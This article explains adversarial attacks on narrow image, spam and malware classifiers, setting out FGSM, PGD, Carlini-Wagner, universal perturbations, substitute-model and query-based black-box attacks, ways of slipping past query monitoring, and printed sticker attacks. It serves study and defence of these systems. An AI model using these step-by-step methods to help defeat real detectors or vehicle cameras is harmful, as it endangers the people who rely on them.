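# How narrow AI classifiers and optimisers are misled by crafted inputs

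## Classifiers, optimisers and the people who try to mislead them

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one job, such as labelling photographs, emails or sound recordings, or searching for the best route, move or design. Such a system can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the system gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. It might be a photograph with slightly altered pixels or an email padded with innocent words. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. It began with spam filters more than twenty years ago and remains an open subject. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a standard example, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda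 but labels an altered copy as something else, though the two look identical to people.

### What classifiers and optimisers compute

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. For example, the software that sorts photographs on a phone receives each picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel if the picture is in colour). It uses these numbers to compute a score for every label, perhaps 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and chooses the label with the highest score. If those are its only labels, it will also label a picture of a kettle as a cat, a dog or a fox. A classifier with two labels, such as a spam filter, needs only one score, and it marks an email as spam if that score is above a threshold and as legitimate otherwise.

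An optimiser searches for the option with the best value of an objective. A route planner, for example, searches the possible routes for the one with the shortest travel time. Its answer is only as good as the objective and the data. If somebody feeds the planner false reports of a traffic jam, it will plan a route around a jam that does not exist, even though its search works correctly. People have manipulated search engines, which rank pages by relevance, in a similar way for decades. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists web search among the contested fields, since webmasters alter pages and links to raise their ranking and engineers change the ranking function to lower it again.

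Programmers can write a route planner's objective by hand, but a modern image classifier learns its rule for telling cats from dogs through training. Training sets the classifier's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. A training program runs labelled examples through the classifier and computes a loss for each, a number that gets smaller as the correct label's score rises. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats the process many times.

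To know which way to adjust, the program needs a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how much the result moves when each quantity changes slightly. Suppose an image has three pixels and the score for "cat" is 2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 1 × (third pixel). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and brightening the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is (2, −3, 1). For a linear classifier like this one, which only multiplies and adds, the gradient is the same for every image. A neural network stacks many such sums with nonlinear steps in between, so its gradient differs from image to image, but standard software can still compute it.

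Training holds the examples fixed and uses the gradient to change the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to find the small change to the input that most increases the model's error.

### Ordinary errors, fog and engineered errors

Every classifier makes some errors on ordinary inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, and these misread about 1.6% and 1.5% of ordinary test images. Classifiers make more errors when inputs differ from their training examples. A car's camera system trained on clear days will do worse in fog. The fog does not depend on the car's software, whereas an attacker engineers an error by choosing a change to the input based on how the particular classifier computes its scores.

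Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that learning methods for "concept drift" allow the source of the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Concept drift and adversarial change have since become separate lines of research. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), excludes natural shifts such as noise or a new setting and covers only changes that an adversary makes with malicious intent.

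Szegedy and colleagues compared crafted changes with random noise on two networks that recognise digits. Changes crafted for each network, averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every image in the training set. Random noise at 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network, and noise at 0.3 caused errors on about 5% of images. Good performance under noise or bad weather is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform under attack.

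### The parts of a threat model

Whether a system withstands attack depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the usual names for these parts. It separates "predictive" systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots.

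NIST sorts attackers' goals into availability (stopping others from using the system), privacy (extracting information about the model or its training data) and integrity (making the system produce wrong outputs). Crafted inputs are mostly used to attack integrity. An untargeted integrity attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker. For example, someone trying to slip past a face-recognition camera can be matched to any wrong name, but someone trying to open another person's account must be matched to that person. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) instead uses "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users, and uses "specific" and "generic" for the errors that NIST calls targeted and untargeted.

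Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, he knows everything, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about how it works, though he may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the type of classifier but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a test against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Biggio and Roli, though, doubt that anyone attacks from complete ignorance. An attacker on an image classifier at least knows that the inputs are pixels. An attacker on a malware detector can waste all his effort if he doesn't know what it examines. If the detector analyses what a program does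 when it runs, adding code that never runs changes nothing.

Access is separate from knowledge, since a person may know a system's weights but be unable to change them. NIST lists, as forms of access, control over the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, along with the ability to submit queries. It also lists a restriction called the "label limit", under which the attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot choose their labels.

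An attacker's access determines when they can attack. An evasion attack targets a finished system in use. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by planting doctored examples in the data. A backdoor attack requires access at both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden rule during training and later shows the system the chosen trigger that sets it off.

NIST wrote these headings for systems that learn from data, but they also apply with little difficulty to a route planner with a hand-written objective. The attacker may want the planner to choose any slow route or a route past a particular shop, may or may not know the planner's formula, and may control the position reports of one phone or thousands.

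### The size of a change

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to an input. Without a limit, anyone could get a picture of a cat labelled "dog" by replacing it with a picture of a dog. The size of the change is measured using what mathematicians call a norm.

If the attacker turns the earlier three-pixel image, with brightness values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), into (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the change is (0.03, −0.04, 0).

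- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one number, ignoring its sign: here 0.04.
- The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.

With a budget of ε = 0.04, the change is allowed under L∞ but forbidden under L2. It raises the "cat" score by 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.18, according to the gradient given earlier. This effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If the attacker had brightened the second pixel by 0.04 instead of darkening it, neither norm would have changed, but the score would have fallen by 0.06.

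The two norms can rank changes to a real image in opposite orders. A digit image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.04 gives an L∞ norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of 0.04 × √784 = 1.12. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 under both measures. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint overall shift but not the white pixel, while an L2 budget of 1.05 allows the white pixel but not the shift. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and its ε.

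A common test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, uses L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255 (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). Talluri, an independent researcher, also objects in this preprint to testing with only one norm, since real attackers combine several kinds of change. The objection holds whatever the preprint's merits, because tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a lot, yet nobody would misread it.

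Outside images, the limit on what an attacker can change depends on the type of input. A spammer can add only so many words before the advertisement stops being effective, and an attacker who writes a malicious file must keep the malicious part working.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers attacked classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. They inserted harmless words into their emails and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers moved their text into attached images in 2005, filter makers responded with text-recognition software, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat it. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest mathematically in 2004. Their filter was a "naive Bayes" classifier, in which each word raises or lowers a total according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail.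 The spammer in their model is an optimiser too, who looks for the changes that bring the total under the threshold with the least effort and gives up if the effort outweighs the gain.

They tried this on a collection with 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them before any were altered, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which allowed for the chance that an innocent-looking email was doctored spam, missed 93. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the second filter knew the spammer's costs and methods exactly, while the spammer assumed that he faced the ordinary filter. When he replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the second missed 164. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that the model gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the filter, which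 no real attacker has, and studied how one might reverse-engineer a classifier.

Early attacks dealt mostly with linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017 open copy of work from 2013) tested whether more complicated classifiers would hold up better, using an attack that follows the gradient of any classifier that has one. The main case was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in the file's structure. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained a copy on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. The attack at first succeeded much less often against neural networks, largely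 because their scores were nearly flat over wide regions and gave it no slope to follow. It succeeded more often once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones. The experiments were run in a laboratory on 1,000 files and did not test a product.

In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues misled neural networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the classifier give x + r the label l while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet, a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, labelled a series of altered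 pictures "ostrich". Many altered images also misled networks other than the one they were made for. Among the digit classifiers, this happened in between 2% and 87% of cases, depending on the pair of networks.

Sources disagree about who came first. Vassilev and colleagues credit the two groups with independent discoveries in 2013, whereas *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) puts the PDF attack before the work on deep networks. Many later papers date the field from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception, citing the spam papers and even earlier work with fake fingerprints. The late date also encouraged a technical misunderstanding. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticises the belief that the weakness is specific to deep networks, since linear classifiers have it too. Szegedy and colleagues' own results support this. One of their linear digit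 classifiers failed on every image after an average change of 0.062 per pixel, about the same change that made their two neural networks fail.

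## Computing a misleading input, with and without access to the model

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate a misleading input directly. This is easiest for a linear classifier. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so attacks on it either use an approximation or recalculate the gradient as they go. An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient from the system's outputs, use the gradient of a similar model, or search for a misleading input without using gradients.

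### A linear classifier worked by hand

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". One picture scores +5. An attacker wants the label "dog" and may change each number by at most 0.06, which is a budget of ε = 0.06 in the L∞ norm. The attacker lowers every number whose weight is +0.1 and raises every number whose weight is −0.1, each by 0.06. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 off the score, so all 1,000 take off 6. The score falls to −1 and the label becomes "dog".

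If he chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel. The score would typically move by 0.006 × √1,000, or about 0.19, so it would nearly always stay between 4.4 and 5.6. The crafted and random changes both alter every number in the picture by exactly 0.06, but the crafted change moves the score about 32 times as far.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the general formula. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the worst change within the budget moves the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ norm of the change stays the same. In the example, any change above 0.05 per number is enough to flip the label. If the picture had 10,000 numbers, with weights of the same size and the same score of +5, anything above 0.005 would do. (The paper also argues that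 neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, which is a separate and more disputed claim.)

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but the attacker can compute the gradient of its loss for one particular image and treat the entries of that gradient as if they were weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

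x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and J is the loss. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The attacker therefore moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. He computes the gradient only once, which takes about as much work as one training step on that image.

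Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can ignore the size of each gradient entry and use only its sign, because changing one pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient of the "cat" score was (2, −3, 1). With ε = 0.04, the best change is (+0.04, −0.04, +0.04), which raises the score by 0.04 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.24. Under an L2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so the best change is proportional to the gradient. With an L2 budget of 0.05, that change raises the score by 0.05 × √(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 0.19.

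The well-known panda picture comes from this paper. The attack targeted GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the altered panda "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records.

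*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also tested FGSM on whole image collections. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of the test images. A neural network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, another network got 87.15% wrong. These values of ε are much larger than the one used for the panda. An ε of 0.25 moves each pixel a quarter of the way from black to white, which anyone can see. The paper justifies this by arguing that each pixel in the MNIST images records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

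To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker reverses the step. He computes the loss as though t were the correct answer and moves each pixel in the direction that reduces it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

### Many small steps

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. For a linear classifier that is enough, but a neural network's gradient changes along the way, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack, though they present it as a multi-step form of FGSM and credit earlier work for it. Each step follows the rule

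xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step has taken it outside. Under L∞ this only means clipping each pixel. Take a pixel that was originally 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If it has reached 0.53 and the gradient favours a further increase, the step takes it to 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

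The attack usually begins from a random point within the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel before first calculating the gradient. The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and a climb can end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The climbs ended at different points but reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

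The extra steps make a clear difference against networks that resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images to make it more robust. It labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0% and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Using more steps and starting points also strengthened the attack on a similar digit network with ε = 0.3, whose accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. By contrast, a single FGSM step cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

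### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damaging one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues had stated the problem in the same way three years earlier. Carlini and Wagner's advance was to find a version of it that standard optimisation software solves well. They minimise

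‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size in the chosen norm, and f measures how far the altered image still is from getting the target label t. Their preferred choice was

f(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

with the scores taken before the network converts them into probabilities. Suppose a picture has a score of 9 for "panda", 4 for "gibbon" and less for everything else, and the target is "gibbon". Then f starts at 9 − 4 = 5. If κ is 0, f falls to 0 when the two scores draw level and goes no lower, so from that point the software can only improve the total by making the change smaller. If κ is 3, it has a reason to keep going until "gibbon" leads by 3. A larger κ thus buys a more confident mistake at the price of a bigger change.

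The constant c sets how large a change the attacker will accept in exchange for progress towards the label. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest c that worked, trying 20 values and allowing 10,000 steps of optimisation for each. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and let the software adjust w freely.

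They compared seven candidates for f and found that the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier work had mostly used. The procedure was typically ten to a hundred times slower than earlier attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which would be unlikely to deter a motivated attacker.

The advantage over simpler methods appears mainly in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on Inception v3, which had labelled them all correctly. They let each method change a photograph as much as it needed to. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average L∞ change in those attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

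| Attack | Any wrong label | Wrong label chosen at random | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated small steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

If any wrong label will do, a single step works as well as any other method, because with 1,000 labels available, some wrong one is usually close by. A particular wrong label may be far away, and a single step in a fixed direction almost never reaches it. Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to obtain any desired label. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks, where the change is 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. The averages for targeted attacks are 0.006 and 0.01, or about one and a half and two and a half levels, though nobody would notice these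 changes by eye either.

As of 2026, no single white-box attack is best against every model, and the strongest tests combine several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used 17 robust models to decide how much computing time to give each of seven attacks that look for the smallest misleading change. Under L∞, most of the time went to a variant of PGD that shrinks the allowed change after each success and enlarges it after each failure, and to a second method restarted from several random points. Under L2, other methods did better. The researchers then tested the combinations on 13 models not used in the selection. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack, a widely used sequence of four attacks, on 12 of the 13 models under L2 and on 10 under L∞.

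Their scoring somewhat favours them, because it compares every attack with the best result from their own pool, which does not include AutoAttack. The L∞ gains were also less than one percentage point on every test model. A well-run attack derived from PGD is therefore still close to the best available for testing a model under L∞.

### One change for many images

The attacks described so far need a new calculation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change that would mislead a network on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current change fails to alter the network's label for an image, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would alter it, adds it, and clips the result to the allowed size. It goes through the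 set repeatedly until the change works on a large enough share of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to build each change, a single pattern added to every image, and tested it on 50,000 different photographs. When no pixel value could shift by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the share of test images whose label changed ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. This figure counts every change of label, including those on images the network had already misclassified, so it isn't quite an error rate. A weaker change built from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still altered more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Many of the altered images ended up with the same few labels, which the researchers suspect cover large regions of the space of possible images.

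Many such patterns can mislead the same network. Shuffling the order of the photographs led the algorithm to produce patterns that looked alike but were nearly unrelated numerically. Because there are so many, they are hard to remove one by one. Training VGG-F further on images carrying ten known patterns reduced the success rate of a newly computed pattern only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

This method is practical for attackers because they can do all the computing in advance. During the attack, they only have to add the same numbers to every picture, and they don't need to know what the picture will show. Attackers who print patterns for a camera to see use a related method that averages over viewpoints instead of going through different images.

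### Attacking a substitute

Most people who might want to mislead a commercial classifier don't have its weights. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists their options as substitute models, repeated queries and gradient estimates. These were already the main options in 2019.

A substitute is a model that the attacker trains to behave like the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes the procedure. The attacker makes up a set of inputs, submits them to the target and records the labels it returns. He trains his own model on these pairs, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the adversarial examples to the target in the hope that they transfer. He does not need the target's training data, and the substitute can be a different kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016)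 used neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, as substitutes for targets that included decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

In the experiments on remote services, a neural network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Each of these two attacks needed only 800 label queries in total, because a finished substitute model can produce any number of adversarial examples without querying the target again.

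*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* explains that the researchers had created the models they attacked under their own accounts, so people overstate these figures when they cite them, as they often do, as attacks on the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adds that customers trained the Google service on their own data, unlike Google's Cloud Vision service, which comes already trained on large amounts of Google's data. The 2016 results show that an attacker can succeed through a remote connection using only the labels a model returns, but not that 800 queries would be enough to imitate a large commercial image classifier.

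### What limits transfer

Transfer works because models trained for the same task often have similar gradients, so a change to the input that misleads one tends to mislead another. Its success depends heavily on the pair of models, both for the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues and for universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation made for VGG-19 changed 73.5% of the labels given by the similar VGG-16, but only 53.6% of those given by GoogLeNet. A perturbation made for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels, but less than half of the labels given by each of the other networks they tried.

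The success of a transferred attack also depends on how the two models were trained. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack that used its own gradients. When they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the results, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had been trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%. An attacker using this last copy would conclude that the target was almost immune, although someone with the target's weights could make it fail on half the images.

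The strongest attack on the substitute does not always transfer best. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's objective as well as their ordinary PGD attack. Computed on the network itself, the two were about equally effective, leaving it 46.8% accurate with Carlini and Wagner's objective and 45.8% with 20-step ordinary PGD. Transferred from the separately trained copy, they left it 78.7% and 64.2% accurate respectively. One likely reason is that the two networks' boundaries differ slightly, so an input that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may fall short of the target's. The constant κ in Carlini and Wagner's objective can help by pushing the input further past the boundary. They used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to a defended one.

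Attacks that rely on a substitute model are also limited by the effort of building one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that studies which count only queries leave out the computing needed to train the substitute, which is considerable for a task as large as ImageNet. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) add in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that the substitute often needs careful design or even some of the target's training data. An attacker can skip the training when the target resembles a model that anyone can download.

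### Using the returned scores

Many services return a score for each possible label as well as the chosen label, which lets an attacker measure the gradient without knowing the weights. In the three-pixel example, the attacker could submit the image, brighten the first pixel by 0.01, submit it again and see the "cat" score rise by 0.02. Dividing 0.02 by 0.01 gives 2, the first entry of the gradient.

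Estimating the gradient by changing one input number at a time takes far too many queries for a real image. Inception v3 takes in 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient would need at least that many queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Practical attacks therefore change all the pixels at once in random directions, measure how each change affects the score, and combine the results into a rough estimate of the gradient. They reduce the number of queries further by searching a smaller space, commonly by dividing the image into tiles and giving all the pixels in a tile the same change.

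Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack does not use the gradient. It is a form of random search, a method that dates from 1963, and it looks for changes to the input that reduce the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding either +ε or −ε to each colour value in a stripe at random.
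2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, choosing at random for each colour.
3. Submit the new image. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
4. Stop as soon as the label is wrong, or go back to step 2.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. In an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a square covering 4% of the image has sides 20 pixels long, and one covering 2% has sides about 14 pixels long. In the published schedule for 10,000 queries, the percentage covered halves eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000.

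There are reasons for these choices. Successful L∞ attacks usually change nearly every pixel by the full ε, so the search saves queries by skipping smaller changes. The networks also process images through small square filters, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found the networks especially sensitive to stripes and to blocks of uniform change. They prove that if the loss is smooth, this general kind of random search eventually reaches a point where the loss is flat. One of the proof's conditions doesn't hold directly for the squares they use, so the evidence for the attack is mainly experimental.

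In untargeted L∞ attacks on several ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method, and it succeeded more often. On some standard benchmarks it even outperformed white-box attacks, which have more information about the model. This can happen because some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Such defences stop attacks that follow the gradient but don't affect those that only compare scores.

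### Using only the label

A service can hide its scores and return only the winning label. Small changes to an image then usually have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two labels. Attackers get round this by starting on the far side of the boundary. In the Boundary Attack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright later set out to improve, the attacker begins with an image that already has the wrong label he wants. He makes random changes that bring it closer to the original and keeps those that preserve the wrong label. This works, but each rejected change uses a query from which he learns nothing.

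Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack also uses the rejected moves. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative study, explains that an untargeted attack starts by adding random noise to the original image until its label changes. The attacker then finds a point on the boundary by binary search. He submits the image halfway between the original and the noisy one, keeps the half of the line between them that contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.

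From this boundary point he sends out a batch of probes, each a tiny step in a random direction. A probe that gets a wrong label counts as +1 and one that gets the original label counts as −1. He multiplies each direction by its +1 or −1 and takes the average:

estimated direction = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

Here B is the number of probes, u is a random direction of length 1, δ is the small step size, and φ is the +1 or −1. A step that restores the original label counts as evidence for going in the opposite direction, so both kinds of answer contribute. Chen and colleagues prove that the average of such estimates approaches the gradient's true direction as the steps get smaller. The estimate works only near the boundary, because anywhere else all the probes return the same label and their average gives no information about direction.

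The attacker next moves in the estimated direction, away from the original label. He begins with a long step and shortens it until the image has a wrong label. He then runs a second binary search, back towards the original image, to find a new boundary point that is usually closer to the original than the last one. He repeats this cycle until the change is small enough or he runs out of queries. If each cycle used 100 probes and about 10 further queries, a limit of 2,000 queries would allow 18 cycles.

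For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a picture that already has the target label, and the rest of the procedure is the same. *Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often than the Boundary Attack and that its median change to the picture is smaller. HopSkipJump also did better against several defended digit classifiers with the same number of queries. Hiding the scores therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

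### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service could notice and respond to an attack that relies on queries. Chen and colleagues mention that in 2019 Google's image service accepted at most 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, an attack of 10,000 queries takes less than six minutes, so the limit does not protect a single image. It is more of an obstacle to altering images in bulk. A thousand images at 10,000 queries each would take nearly four days, and the service may charge for every query.

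A limit on each customer's total queries would be more effective than a limit per minute, but it would also affect honest customers with many photographs to sort. It would do little against an attacker who can open several accounts.

Monitoring checks for a suspicious pattern of queries rather than a high number of them. A search such as Square Attack submits thousands of nearly identical images, which few honest customers would do. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them. They note that this would mostly stop attacks that use queries inefficiently, and give this as one reason for wanting an attack that needs fewer. An attacker could also slow down or spread the queries over several accounts so that no single account shows the pattern.

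Attacks through a substitute model are harder to detect because the queries are used to train the substitute and need not cluster around any one image. The 800 queries that were enough against Amazon and Google could pass for a small customer's traffic. An attacker who starts with a public model doesn't need to query the target at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern for VGG-19 without querying ResNet-152, a network of quite different design, and it changed 58.0% of ResNet-152's labels.

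## Stickers, patches and altered objects in front of a camera

The attacks described so far edit the numbers that a classifier receives. An attacker trying to mislead a car or a security camera usually can't access those numbers and can only change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The camera then turns the scene into numbers that differ somewhat from the ones the attacker planned.

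### Why printed attacks fail

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles to misleading a classifier by altering a road sign. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change as the car approaches, and the light varies too. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas a digital attack usually alters both. Printers reproduce colours slightly inaccurately. Changing an image file by one or two brightness levels can mislead a network, but a camera may not register so small a change on a real sign.

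A small camera movement can defeat the attack on the linear classifier from the previous section. That attack worked because the direction of every change matched the sign of its weight. If the picture shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. When neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half the changes push the score the wrong way, and the attack does no better than random noise. Misalignment also weakens attacks on real networks, though the effect is less extreme.

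*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes early experiments with conflicting results. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and showed that some still misled a classifier. But the phone faced the page almost straight on, and in 2017 Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks would not easily survive realistic changes in viewpoint.

### Optimising over many views

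Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for an image or object that gets the target label on average over many simulated photographs:

maximise over x′: E over t ~ T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original and x′ is the altered version. Each t is one random transformation, such as a 20-degree rotation combined with dimmer light, and T is the range of transformations the attacker expects. E is the average. P is the probability that the classifier gives the target label, d measures how different the two versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets the penalty for that difference.

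Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the left and from the right. A second pattern gives it 0.6 from all three positions. Using natural logarithms and ignoring the penalty, the first pattern averages −3.07 and the second −0.51, so the second scores higher under EOT. A very low probability in any one view greatly reduces a pattern's average because its logarithm is a large negative number.

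The software draws new transformations at each step, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average gradient. This also works for solid objects. In a simple rendering, every pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the software can work back from an error in the picture to a change in those colours. A change that works across a wider range of views generally has to be more visible.

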